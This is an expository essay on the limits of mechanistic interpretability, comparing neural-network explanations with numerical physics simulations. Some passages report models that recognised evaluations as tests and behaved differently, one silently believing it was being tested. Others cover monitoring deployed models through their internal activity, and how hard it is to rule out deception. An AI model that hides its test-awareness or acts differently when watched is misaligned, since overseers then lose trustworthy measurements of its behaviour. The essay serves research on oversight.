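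Other predictions were less successful. Haiku adds 36 and 59 using some features for the last digits and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku output 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku output 91.

Some of the agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. Within that range, their procedure guarantees that direct effects on other features match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

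### How much the description reproduces

A more demanding test removes the error terms and lets the transcoder run on its own. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a smaller, 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million features. The substitute chose the same next token as the original model on 50 percent of prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which excludes the easiest tokens.

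The team also tested whether the graphs predicted the effects of interventions. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. When the team made the same change in the original model and the adjusted substitute, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). The differences grew considerably in later layers. This resembles the build-up of small errors that spoiled the shorter proofs about small networks, but here it affects typical behaviour, not only the worst case.

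Shrinking a graph to make it readable further reduces how much it explains. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important parts of a graph comes from features rather than error terms. For one prompt about an acronym, the score fell from 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough and depends on their own judgement, and the cases they published come from the successes. They say that even in those cases, the findings cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

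The method fails in some systematic ways. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, but the graph did not show how it picked 1945, because the choice depended on attention patterns that the method holds fixed. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Recognizing a familiar name suppresses Haiku's "can't answer" features, so an explanation of why it invents a fact may depend on a feature that is inactive.

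Ameisen and colleagues also could not trace why a model refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and worked badly on this strange prompt, so almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. This failure matters more for safety than the previous one because developers most need to know what a model is doing when prompts are strange.

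Misnamed features are another source of error. Addition is unusual because the team could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. This revealed numerous mistakes in the names they had given the same features from text examples. For example, they had taken a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to be one for any sum ending in 5. Names for features such as harm or deception can't be checked this way, because nobody can run the complete set of cases.

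### Translating activity into text

Newer tools translate a model's activity directly into words, without building a graph. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes a list of activity values in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the values from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

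Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool's descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this. The team supported these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it.

The training reward does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. If the two copies used "blue" as a code for suspicion, the reconstruction could be just as good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they studied. This is evidence that the tool is useful on average, but it does not show whether any single description is correct.

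The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. For each layer, it uses one table of numbers that describes how small changes in activity affect later parts of the network, on average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy values that distort this average. Their improved version sorts the activity into clusters, gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings, and filters out spurious words. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but the need for such a filter shows that the readings contain estimation errors.

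### Several explanations for one network

Even perfect measurements might not settle which mechanism a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. In one example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "either input but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

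Méloux and colleagues tried both of the field's main strategies. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same outputs as the whole, and then interprets its neurons. Many different circuits reproduced XOR without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, researchers change those values in both the algorithm and the network and check that the outputs still agree. Both algorithms they tried passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network.

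For modular addition, the right formula fitted the network better than the wrong one, but for XOR, incompatible explanations all had perfect scores. XOR has only four possible inputs, which constrain an explanation very little, so a richer task might rule out more candidates. But a larger network also has many more candidate explanations, and nobody can list them all.

Méloux and colleagues point out that a user who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. XOR has only four possible inputs, so every perfect circuit is equally good. But a language model will receive inputs that nobody has tested, and two explanations that agree on all the tested prompts may disagree on a new one.

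### Why circuit searches are hard and unstable

The XOR network has 18 connections, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible subsets of connections. A model with 1,000 components has about 10³⁰¹ possible subsets of components. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers cannot enumerate the circuits of a complex model.

Finding the smallest circuit that preserves a network's output is hard in general, even with clever searching. Suppose each input activates some of the neurons in a hidden layer, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is active. A circuit that still outputs 1 on every input must keep at least one active neuron for each input. Finding the smallest such circuit is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard and is the same problem as finding the fewest fire stations that can reach every house in a town.

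Practical methods therefore score components one at a time, usually by changing a component and measuring the effect on the output. These scores can be wrong when components are redundant. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the output, removing just one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant, even though removing both would break the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it is common in neural networks.

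The same paper, a critique of the field's statistical methods, cites evidence that circuits also vary with minor experimental choices. Some of this variation is ordinary sampling error. Suppose a component's effect averages 0.10 and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. On 100 prompts the standard error is 0.05, so if the method keeps every component with a measured effect above 0.10, it will keep this one about half the time. Two searches on different prompts would give different results for about half of such components. More prompts would reduce this error but would not help choose between circuits that fit equally well.

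### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The title of the *Dead Salmons* paper refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity was related to the emotions in the pictures. The scientists had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. About 50 of every 1,000 independent tests on pure noise will give a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

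*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the random network and compared its activity with each review's label, positive or negative. In several layers, some patterns of activity correlated with the label at the 0.05 significance level. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activity, also predicted the label better than chance.

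The correlations would probably disappear after a correction for multiple tests. The probe succeeds because a random network still passes on information about which words it received, and the probe can learn that "awful" tends to occur in negative reviews. Its success shows that the network's activity contains this information, but not that the network computes or uses sentiment. According to the same paper, other teams have obtained seemingly interpretable features from sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers, and even intervention-based methods can produce explanations of random networks.

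The proposed safeguard is to also run every analysis on randomised copies of the network. Suppose a probe is right 85 percent of the time on the trained model and 78 percent on the random copies, and guessing would give 50 percent. Training then accounts for 7 of the 35 points above chance. If the trained model also scores higher than each of 99 random copies, the p-value is 0.01. In the paper's tests of this kind on probes, some apparent effects disappeared and others became much smaller. Researchers can also randomise only one block of layers, or compare with a partly trained model, to help locate the source of an effect.

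The paper calls this comparison a low bar, because a real effect can still have several explanations. It asks researchers to state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, then report how often its answers are wrong and how uncertain that figure is. A simple way to put error bars on a circuit is to repeat the search on resampled prompts and report how often each component appears. The paper cites hypothesis tests for circuits by Shi and colleagues (2024) as the closest existing example of the practice it recommends.

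If a circuit correctly predicted a language model's behaviour on each of N independently drawn prompts, its error rate would have the same 3/N upper bound that ordinary testing gives, as long as later prompts came from the same distribution. Compact proofs like those of Gross and colleagues would give a worst-case guarantee, but current descriptions of language models leave out too much to support one.

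### The laboratories change their aims

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, proposes choosing problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress by experiment. Nanda had earlier led the analysis of modular addition.

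Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* draws partly on his team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. The team at first judged the autoencoders by how well they reconstructed a model's activity. When it tested them on useful tasks, they were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simple probes were better at detecting concepts the researchers could already name.

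The other experience was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in tests because it had recognised them as tests. Researchers recorded the model's activity h on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference during later runs:

h → h − c(h_test − h_real)

where c sets the strength of the change. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, so researchers could try to measure its behaviour again. They needed no account of the model's mechanisms to do this. Nor could they be sure that the subtraction removed every sign by which the model might recognise a test.

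Nanda considers it too narrow to aim for an understanding complete enough to rule out deception, and says interpretability is "not a silver bullet". Although one good measurement is enough to find a deceptive mechanism, ruling out all of them requires an account with no important gaps. Attribution graphs have large gaps, which are largest on unusual prompts. Such measurements can therefore add to other safeguards, but they cannot yet support a claim of very high reliability.

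Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim to understand models' mechanisms fully and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers also need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on computer systems.

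Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that translate the models' internal activity into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That reliability is hard to achieve when dangerous conversations are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, a million conversations would include ten dangerous ones. A monitor that catches 90 percent of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would catch nine of the ten and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

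### The case for continuing

Some researchers think the field is giving up on full explanations too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that superposition was largely a misreading and that researchers can study neurons directly. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. Preliminary audits of the more recent Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, suggest that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses the audit includes.

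Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that strongly activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activity simulated from its description, they recovered 73 percent of the lost performance that such a simulation could restore.

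This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the descriptions were tested by using them to make predictions. The tests were still fairly lenient. It is easier to distinguish the text that most strongly activates a neuron from random text than from text that nearly activates it, and the simulation covered only strong activations. A 2.9 percent rise in average loss could also hide large changes on rare inputs. Even an accurate description of every neuron would not explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

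If Cammarata is right, researchers could do without transcoders and so avoid the error terms that obscured the scrambled request. They would still face the problem that several explanations can fit a network perfectly, which Méloux and colleagues found in the XOR experiments when they examined a network's own neurons.

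## Comparison with physical equations that are solved numerically

Perhaps nobody needs a full explanation of a neural network's mechanism. Engineers calculate the airflow over a wing, tomorrow's weather and the paths of spacecraft from differential equations, which relate changing quantities to one another. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that such equations are usually easy to write down and hard to solve. Most have no closed-form solution in realistic cases, so a computer works out the answer step by step. Hardly anyone concludes that engineers therefore do not understand airflow. By the same reasoning, we may already understand a neural network well enough if we can run it, even though nobody can solve it analytically.

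This is a good argument against requiring a closed form. How much more it supports depends on why engineers trust their calculations, and being able to run them is only a small part of the reason.

### Why engineers trust numerical answers

A computer cannot store a continuous curve, so it works with the curve's values at points a distance h apart. The standard approximation to the second derivative uses three of them:

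f″(x) ≈ (f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h))/h²

For f(x) = sin(πx) at x = ½, the exact answer is −π², or about −9.8696.

| Step h | Computed value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9.7887 | 0.081 |
| 0.05 | −9.8493 | 0.020 |
| 0.025 | −9.8645 | 0.005 |

Halving the step size h cuts the error to about a quarter, because the error is nearly proportional to h². The answers therefore converge on the exact one at a known rate, at least until the steps are so small that rounding error exceeds the error from the step size.

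An engineer who knows how quickly the error shrinks with the step size can estimate the error without knowing the right answer. If halving the step removes three-quarters of the error, the answers before and after halving differ by three times the error that remains. The first two answers differ by 0.0606, so the second should be off by about 0.0202, which is close to its actual error of 0.0203.

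Solution verification applies this idea to whole simulations. Engineers repeat a calculation on finer and finer grids and check that a quantity, such as the drag on a wing, converges at the expected rate. The estimate can mislead them if even the finest grid is too coarse for that rate to apply.

People who solve equations numerically also have to keep errors from growing from one step to the next. In the simplest scheme for heat spreading along a rod, with time step k, grid spacing h and suitable units, each step can multiply an error that alternates in sign along the grid by 1 − 4k/h². If k is 0.6h², the multiplier is −1.4, and a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 1 within 110 steps. If k is 0.4h², the error dies out. Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable in the same way when the curvature exceeds 2/η. For a large class of linear equations, a theorem that Peter Lax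 and Robert Richtmyer published in 1956 guarantees that a scheme converges if it is stable and its equations approach the true ones as the steps shrink.

Conserved quantities provide another check. A weight on a frictionless spring never gains or loses energy, but the crudest numerical method multiplies its energy by 1 + h² at every time step of length h. With h = 0.01, the energy grows by a factor of 2.7 over 10,000 steps, or about 16 swings. An engineer can tell from this growth that the simulation is wrong without knowing where the weight should be. However, a simulation that conserves energy can still put the weight in the wrong place.

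Of these checks, only validation, the comparison with measurements, tests whether the equations describe the real system. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac quotes Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that specialises in turbulence, as estimating that physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests take up roughly half the time and cost of developing a new aeroplane. Beroz blames the poor quality of simulation software. Someone who works on turbulence may have an interest in saying so, but aircraft makers clearly do not rely on simulation alone.

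Sometimes people have to act before they can compare a prediction with measurements. Cities, for example, are building storm drains now for rain that may fall decades from now. In *Headlines and inside stories*, the climate scientist Tapio Schneider (2026) argues that trust in such predictions has to come from an auditable chain of steps between the inputs and the outcome, in which each step has known limits and can be tested separately. He accepts that a black-box AI weather model can be trustworthy, because forecasters can check it every day.

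Many clouds are smaller than the grid cells of a climate model, so modellers have to approximate their overall effect. Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) singles out clouds as a reason it is hard to predict how hot the planet will get.

### Chaos and ensembles

For some systems, even an excellent method cannot predict the details for long. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with the logistic map, a simple model of how a population changes from one generation to the next:

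xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

After ten generations, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.530 and one of 0.52 gives 0.996. The gap between two values that start close together doubles each generation on average, so measuring the starting value ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only about three generations.

Forecasters deal with chaos by running an ensemble, a set of simulations from slightly different starts. If the starts range from 0.5095 to 0.5105, the results range from 0.09 to 0.11 after five steps and from 0.09 to 0.94 after ten. Forecasters can see from this spread that the forecast is good at step five and nearly worthless at step ten. Long-run statistics are still predictable, since from almost every start the population is above 0.9 about 20 percent of the time. This is why a climate model can be useful decades ahead, well beyond the range of any weather forecast.

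Forecasters can also test an ensemble against the observed weather. It should rain on about 70 percent of the days for which 70 percent of the simulations predict rain.

### Turning a computation into a proof

Interval arithmetic, which network verifiers use, can turn an approximate answer into a theorem. Suppose we want to prove that x² = 2 has a solution near 1.414. The square of 1.414 is 1.999396, which is too small by 0.000604. Now consider the rule

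T(x) = x − (x² − 2)/2.828

which leaves x unchanged only if x² is exactly 2. It moves 1.414 by about 0.0002. Between 1.413 and 1.415, its slope is never larger than 0.0008 in size, so it maps this interval into itself and brings any two points more than a thousand times closer together. A standard theorem then guarantees exactly one unchanged point in the interval. An exact solution therefore exists, and it lies within 0.00022 of the guess. For differential equations the method is the same, except that x is a whole function and the computer has to keep track of a great many rounding errors.

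In 1963 Edward Lorenz reduced the equations for convection in the atmosphere to three variables. The simulated paths circled two centres in an irregular order and traced out a butterfly-shaped set, the Lorenz attractor. Nobody could prove that the exact equations have such an attractor until Warwick Tucker did so in 1999, using interval methods.

Tucker used small rectangles to cover part of a plane that the paths cross. For each rectangle, a computer calculated bounds containing every path that starts there, up to its next crossing of the plane. Every path landed inside the covered part, and nearby paths spread apart in a controlled way, which is enough to prove that the attractor exists and is chaotic. Paths that come very close to one resting point can take arbitrarily long to return, so Tucker handled those with formulas. A finite computation therefore proved a result about infinitely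 many paths over unlimited time. Branch and bound covers a network's input space in a similar way, but Tucker had to cover only part of a plane, while the input space of an image classifier has thousands of dimensions.

### The Navier–Stokes results of 2026

Two computer-checked proofs from 2026 show that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, do not always stay smooth. The comparison often comes with the remark that engineers use these equations although nobody knows whether their solutions always stay smooth, which is now out of date.

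OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented a proof that a fluid starting at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force, while its energy stays finite. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. The proof resolved the problem because the official version allows such a force.

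In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, making heavy use of AI, proved that a fluid can also blow up without an outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their strategy as constructing an approximate solution numerically and then converting it into an exact one with rigorous perturbation theory. The proof about x² = 2 uses the same idea. In the abstract of a July talk, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buckmaster had explained that interval arithmetic gives ordinary computer arithmetic certified error bounds, so that numerical evidence can become proof.

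The approximate solution is discretely self-similar, which means that the same pattern of flow keeps recurring on a smaller scale. Suppose that each repetition halves its size. Under the equations, its speed then doubles and the next repetition takes a quarter of the time, so infinitely many repetitions fit into

1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3

times the duration of the first. The energy in the shrinking region halves each time, because the square of the speed quadruples while the volume falls to an eighth.

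An abstract on the University of Cambridge website describes an earlier proof of this kind, for a fluid without viscosity next to a boundary. The hard part was showing that the numerically constructed pattern is stable. The mathematicians split the problem into a main part, which they bounded sharply by analysis, and a finite remainder, which they controlled with a computer.

A computer check applies only to the formal version of a proof. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's formal proof, written in the language Lean, does not correspond to the accompanying written proof. This criticism applies to the written argument and does not affect the formal theorem. But people have to read the formal statement carefully to know what the computer has checked, as they would with a proof about a neural network.

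The blow-up results change very little for engineers. Beroz's short answer to how the September proof affects engineering was "not much". A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast. When energy concentrates in a very small region, the fluid's compressibility and the motion of its molecules begin to matter, and the equations no longer describe the fluid. Schneider points out that in ordinary turbulence viscosity dissipates the energy at a small but finite scale, so the equations remain valid. Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac that what matters is whether the approximation is good enough within its range of validity.

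In theory, though, nobody can now hope to prove that every smooth flow stays smooth, which would have guaranteed that a good simulation of any such flow converges over any length of time. Engineers have to check each flow separately, as they already did. If they ever simulated a blow-up, the highest speed would keep rising as they refined the grid.

This history supports the comparison with neural networks in one respect. Engineers used the equations successfully for well over a century without knowing whether solutions always stay smooth. They could do so because they had convergence tests, conservation laws and measurements for the flows they cared about.

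### Where the comparison holds

The rules for both fluids and trained neural networks are known, and anyone with enough computing power can work out a single case. Networks are easier in this respect because a network's formula describes it exactly, apart from rounding, whereas the Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous although it consists of molecules.

Trained neural networks and numerically solved physical equations can both be very sensitive to small differences. Rounding alone can change a language model's whole answer, much as a small error in measuring today's temperature can change next week's forecast. This sensitivity does not rule out understanding either system.

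Turbulent flows and trained networks also both have predictable averages. The drag on a wing is the combined effect of many eddies, and engineers can predict it without predicting any one of them. Similarly, a language model's average loss follows smooth scaling laws. These averages are less useful to someone who depends on a single outcome, such as a patient who asks a chatbot about a medicine, because they don't predict individual answers.

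### Training as a complex system

The comparison fits training better than it fits the trained network. Stein and Raidl treat training as a complex dynamical system, in which the weights correspond to the states of a natural system's parts and the training data correspond to its environment. The table extends their comparison to a trained network in use.

| | Fluid simulation | Training | Trained network in use |
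|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Speed and pressure at grid points | Weights | Activity of neurons |
| Rule | Stepwise version of the Navier–Stokes equations | Gradient step | Weighted sums and ReLUs |
| Outside conditions | Boundaries and forces | Training data | Input |
| Limit of ever smaller steps | Exact solution | Gradient flow | None |

Training also has a form of convergence as the step size shrinks. In the one-weight network with input 2 and target 6, one step of size 0.05 takes the weight from 1 to 1.8. Starting again from 1, two steps of half that size take it to 1.72, and four steps of a quarter the size take it to 1.688. Still smaller steps bring it closer to 1.659, the value gradient flow gives.

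Some networks also have conserved quantities under gradient flow, such as a² − b² in the two-weight network. A training step of finite size η multiplies this quantity by 1 − η²(s − ab)², where s is the target for ab. Its drift therefore shows the effect of finite steps, just as energy drift does for the spring.

However, developers are not trying to follow gradient flow. Large steps save computation, and at the edge of stability they also lead to different weights than gradient flow would. Using smaller steps would therefore produce a different network, which might not be better.

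Stein and Raidl use the analogy to explain why training is hard to understand. They suggest that one cause is feedback, because every weight affects the gradient and the gradient determines how every weight changes. In nature, feedback of this kind often prevents scientists from finding a formula for a system's behaviour. Feedback cannot be the whole explanation for networks, because theorists have exactly solved some systems that have it, including the two-weight network and two bodies orbiting each other under gravity.

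Another cause is sensitivity to the starting weights. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which a change to one parameter of the distribution of starting weights decided whether training worked, or altered test error by up to 12 percent. This differs somewhat from the logistic map, because a new distribution can change every starting weight at once. They acknowledge that the conclusion depends on what counts as a small change. Their example of sensitivity to data is more convincing. An invisible change to one training image reversed a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

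Scientists can never measure the starting state of the atmosphere exactly, whereas AI developers know the starting weights, the data and the update rule. Stein and Raidl argue that developers still lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee a system's characteristic behaviour without exact calculation and to control it.

Engineers have a lot of this kind of understanding of fluids. They know that doubling a car's speed roughly quadruples its drag, and that flows around objects of the same shape look alike if they have the same Reynolds number, which compares the effects of momentum and viscosity. This lets them test a small model in a wind tunnel in place of a large aircraft. Developers have similar scaling rules for the step size, but for little else.

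Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be unavoidable, because removing feedback and sensitivity would change how networks learn. This is plausible for the path of each weight, but less so for coarser descriptions, since central flows already predict the smoothed path of training in small networks. Stein and Raidl recommend looking for the right level of detail at which to simplify.

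### Where the comparison breaks down

An engineer whose drag calculation is off by 5 percent can find out how much of the error comes from the grid and reduce that part by refining the grid. A forward pass has no grid, so a developer whose network misreads an X-ray cannot reduce the error this way. More precise arithmetic computes the network's formula more accurately, but if the formula does not match the world, the output is still wrong.

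A forward pass has no discretisation error. This is an advantage, but it means that trust in the network has to come entirely from validation. The closest equivalent to refining a grid is training a larger network, which lowers the average loss. But each network has its own weights, and the answers to a particular question need not converge as the networks grow. If three models of increasing size answer "yes", "no" and "yes", their answers provide no estimate of the error. Diffusion models do have a step size to refine, because they remove noise gradually. Smaller steps make them follow their learned score more accurately but do not correct errors in the score.

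Another difference is that physical equations express independently tested laws. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which scientists had tested on planets and pendulums long before anyone simulated a wing. An engineer can measure a liquid's viscosity in a thin tube and use the same number to predict how fast a ball sinks in it. Training fits all of a network's weights together, and nobody can measure a single weight in a separate experiment.

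The best reply to this objection is that engineering models contain fitted numbers too. The widely used k–ε model of turbulence has five. Some fitted parts now come from machine learning. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers use machine learning to simplify a longstanding turbulence problem* describes how Jianou Jiang and Budimir Rosic combined machine learning with turbulence physics to find a simple formula for a difficult part of flow modelling. The difference between such models and neural networks is therefore one of degree, but it is very large, because engineers can read a short formula and test it on many kinds of flow, and tested laws govern the rest of the calculation. Physical models also become less reliable when they depend heavily on such approximations, as they do for clouds.

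A network also has no known conservation law that would expose a wrong answer. If a simulated spring gains energy, the simulation is wrong. If a chatbot names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the developer has no known quantity to check inside the network that would reveal the error. Checking that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 doesn't help, because the last step of the network forces them to.

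Developers can make up for part of this with consistency checks, such as checking that a model does not assign a high probability both to a statement and to its negation. As with energy, an answer can pass such a check and still be wrong. Some tasks allow much stronger checks. A computer can run tests on a program that a model has written, or verify a formal proof line by line. AI systems did much of the work on the Navier–Stokes proofs, and mathematicians could rely on the formal theorems without understanding those systems. This works only where the answer itself can be checked, which excludes most advice, summaries and decisions.

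Both fields face sensitivity to small changes, but it is also harder to manage in networks. Forecasters use ensembles to find out when small differences matter, but random changes to a network's input can miss the dangerous ones. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values and every weight is 1 or −1. Moving each pixel up or down at random by a small amount ε typically changes the score by about 388ε, because most of the effects cancel. Matching the direction of each change to the sign of its weight changes the score by 150,528ε, about 388 times as much as the random ensemble would suggest.

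Weather centres face a milder version of this problem, because nobody designs atmospheric disturbances to defeat a forecast. Some centres calculate which small disturbances would grow fastest and include those in the ensemble. Developers can likewise use gradients to search for harmful changes, and a verifier can cover every change in a small region. But chatbot users can keep trying prompts until one gets past the safeguards.

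Finally, developers select networks by their test scores. Stein and Raidl say that researchers usually accept a network if it performs well on the test set, and otherwise adjust the settings and train again. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent, tests each on 1,000 questions, and keeps the one with the best score. If the networks' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 91.8 percent on average, so the developer will overestimate that network's accuracy.

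Engineers can make the same mistake when they adjust a simulation until it matches wind-tunnel data. In both fields the remedy is to predict new cases before seeing the results. Highly capable models are harder to test because they may recognise a test and behave differently, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, whereas air flows the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Fresh questions do not solve this problem if the model can still recognise them as a test. The problem hardly arises for a weather network, since every forecast is for a day that has not happened yet, and the next day's measurements test the same forecasts that people use.

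## Learned models and equation solvers on the same physical problem

Some networks do the same job as an equation solver, so researchers can compare the accuracy of the two. They can also search the network's weights for the physics that is explicit in the solver's formulas.

### Weights that look random

*Is the end of insight in sight?* (Tucny, Durve and Succi, 2025) examines a network that calculates how a thin gas flows through a regular array of cylinders. In such a gas, molecules travel so far between collisions that the Navier–Stokes equations become inaccurate. Physicists instead use the Boltzmann equation, which tracks how many molecules have each position and velocity. The conventional solver simulates a random sample of molecules and their collisions.

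The network takes three numbers: the two coordinates of a point, and the average distance between collisions divided by the width of a cylinder. It returns six numbers that give the velocity, pressure and stresses at that point. It has nine hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

This network was trained mainly to match the conventional solver's results, so it is too strong to say, as people often do, that it was trained to satisfy the Boltzmann equation. The loss term for matching those results had ten times the combined weight of the terms for the cylinder walls and for the conservation of mass and momentum. According to *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for microflows* (2025), which introduced the network, only three equations were available for the six outputs, so the data had to determine the rest.

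On a grid, the Boltzmann equation links each point only to its neighbours, so the non-zero entries in its coefficient matrix lie in a band along the diagonal. Tucny and colleagues found no trace of this pattern in the trained weights. The weights in the deepest layer nearly followed a bell curve centred on zero.

A second study, *Two ways to knowledge?* (Tucny, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), repeated the exercise with the Burgers equation, a simple model of a fluid in one dimension:

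∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x + ν ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the speed and ν is the viscosity. A smooth wave steepens into a shock, and the network reproduced the shock well. Its weights again looked random. Apart from a few outliers, the eigenvalues of each weight matrix filled a disc, as those of a random matrix do.

The weights were not quite Gaussian in either network. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, is 3 for a Gaussian and 1.8 for a flat distribution. It was about 2.4 in the gas network and between 2.0 and 2.3 in the Burgers network. Common software draws the initial weights from a flat distribution, so some of the randomness may be left over from the start of training. Comparing the weights before and after training would help settle this.

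The structure may still lie in combinations of weights. Tucny, Durve and Succi argued against this in the preprint of the gas study, saying that a product of Gaussian-like tables is effectively random. That is true of independent tables, but training adjusts all the layers together. For example, the entries of a random rotation in 100 dimensions and of the rotation that undoes it look like draws from a bell curve, yet the product of the two rotations leaves every input unchanged. This shows that random-looking tables can have an orderly product, although the non-linear step between real layers rules out this exact cancellation.

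A histogram may not show even a strong pattern within one table. Suppose a 100-by-100 table contains random numbers with standard deviation 0.1, and training adds or subtracts 0.05 from every entry in a pattern that links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. The histogram would still look like a single bell curve, but the table would amplify that combination of inputs about fivefold, while a random table amplifies any combination at most about twofold. The outliers in the Burgers network may be patterns of this kind, and Tucny and colleagues suggest that they mark a few favoured directions.

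The search for a band along the diagonal was also unlikely to succeed. Each network receives one point at a time, so its neurons do not represent neighbouring grid points, and reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections does not change the output. The two studies are good evidence that nobody can read the physics directly off the weights, but weak evidence that the physics is absent. Tucny and colleagues accept that weights may be the wrong thing to inspect.

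### Filters in turbulence networks

Subel, Guan and colleagues at Rice University had more success with a network whose weights do have a spatial order. Their paper, *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure* (2022), studies simulations of two-dimensional turbulence on a grid too coarse to resolve the smallest eddies. A conventional solver calculates the large-scale flow, and a convolutional network supplies one missing term, the effect of the small eddies on the large ones. The network has about a million weights, arranged in some 40,000 kernels, according to Rice University's *Scientific AI's 'black box' is no match for 200-year-old method*. Each kernel is a 5-by-5 table of weights that slides across the flow to compute weighted sums.

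The kernels looked meaningless as tables of numbers, so the team applied Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves. Sliding a kernel across a wave multiplies the wave by a factor that depends on its wavelength. In one dimension, the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) multiplies a wave by

½ + ½ cos k

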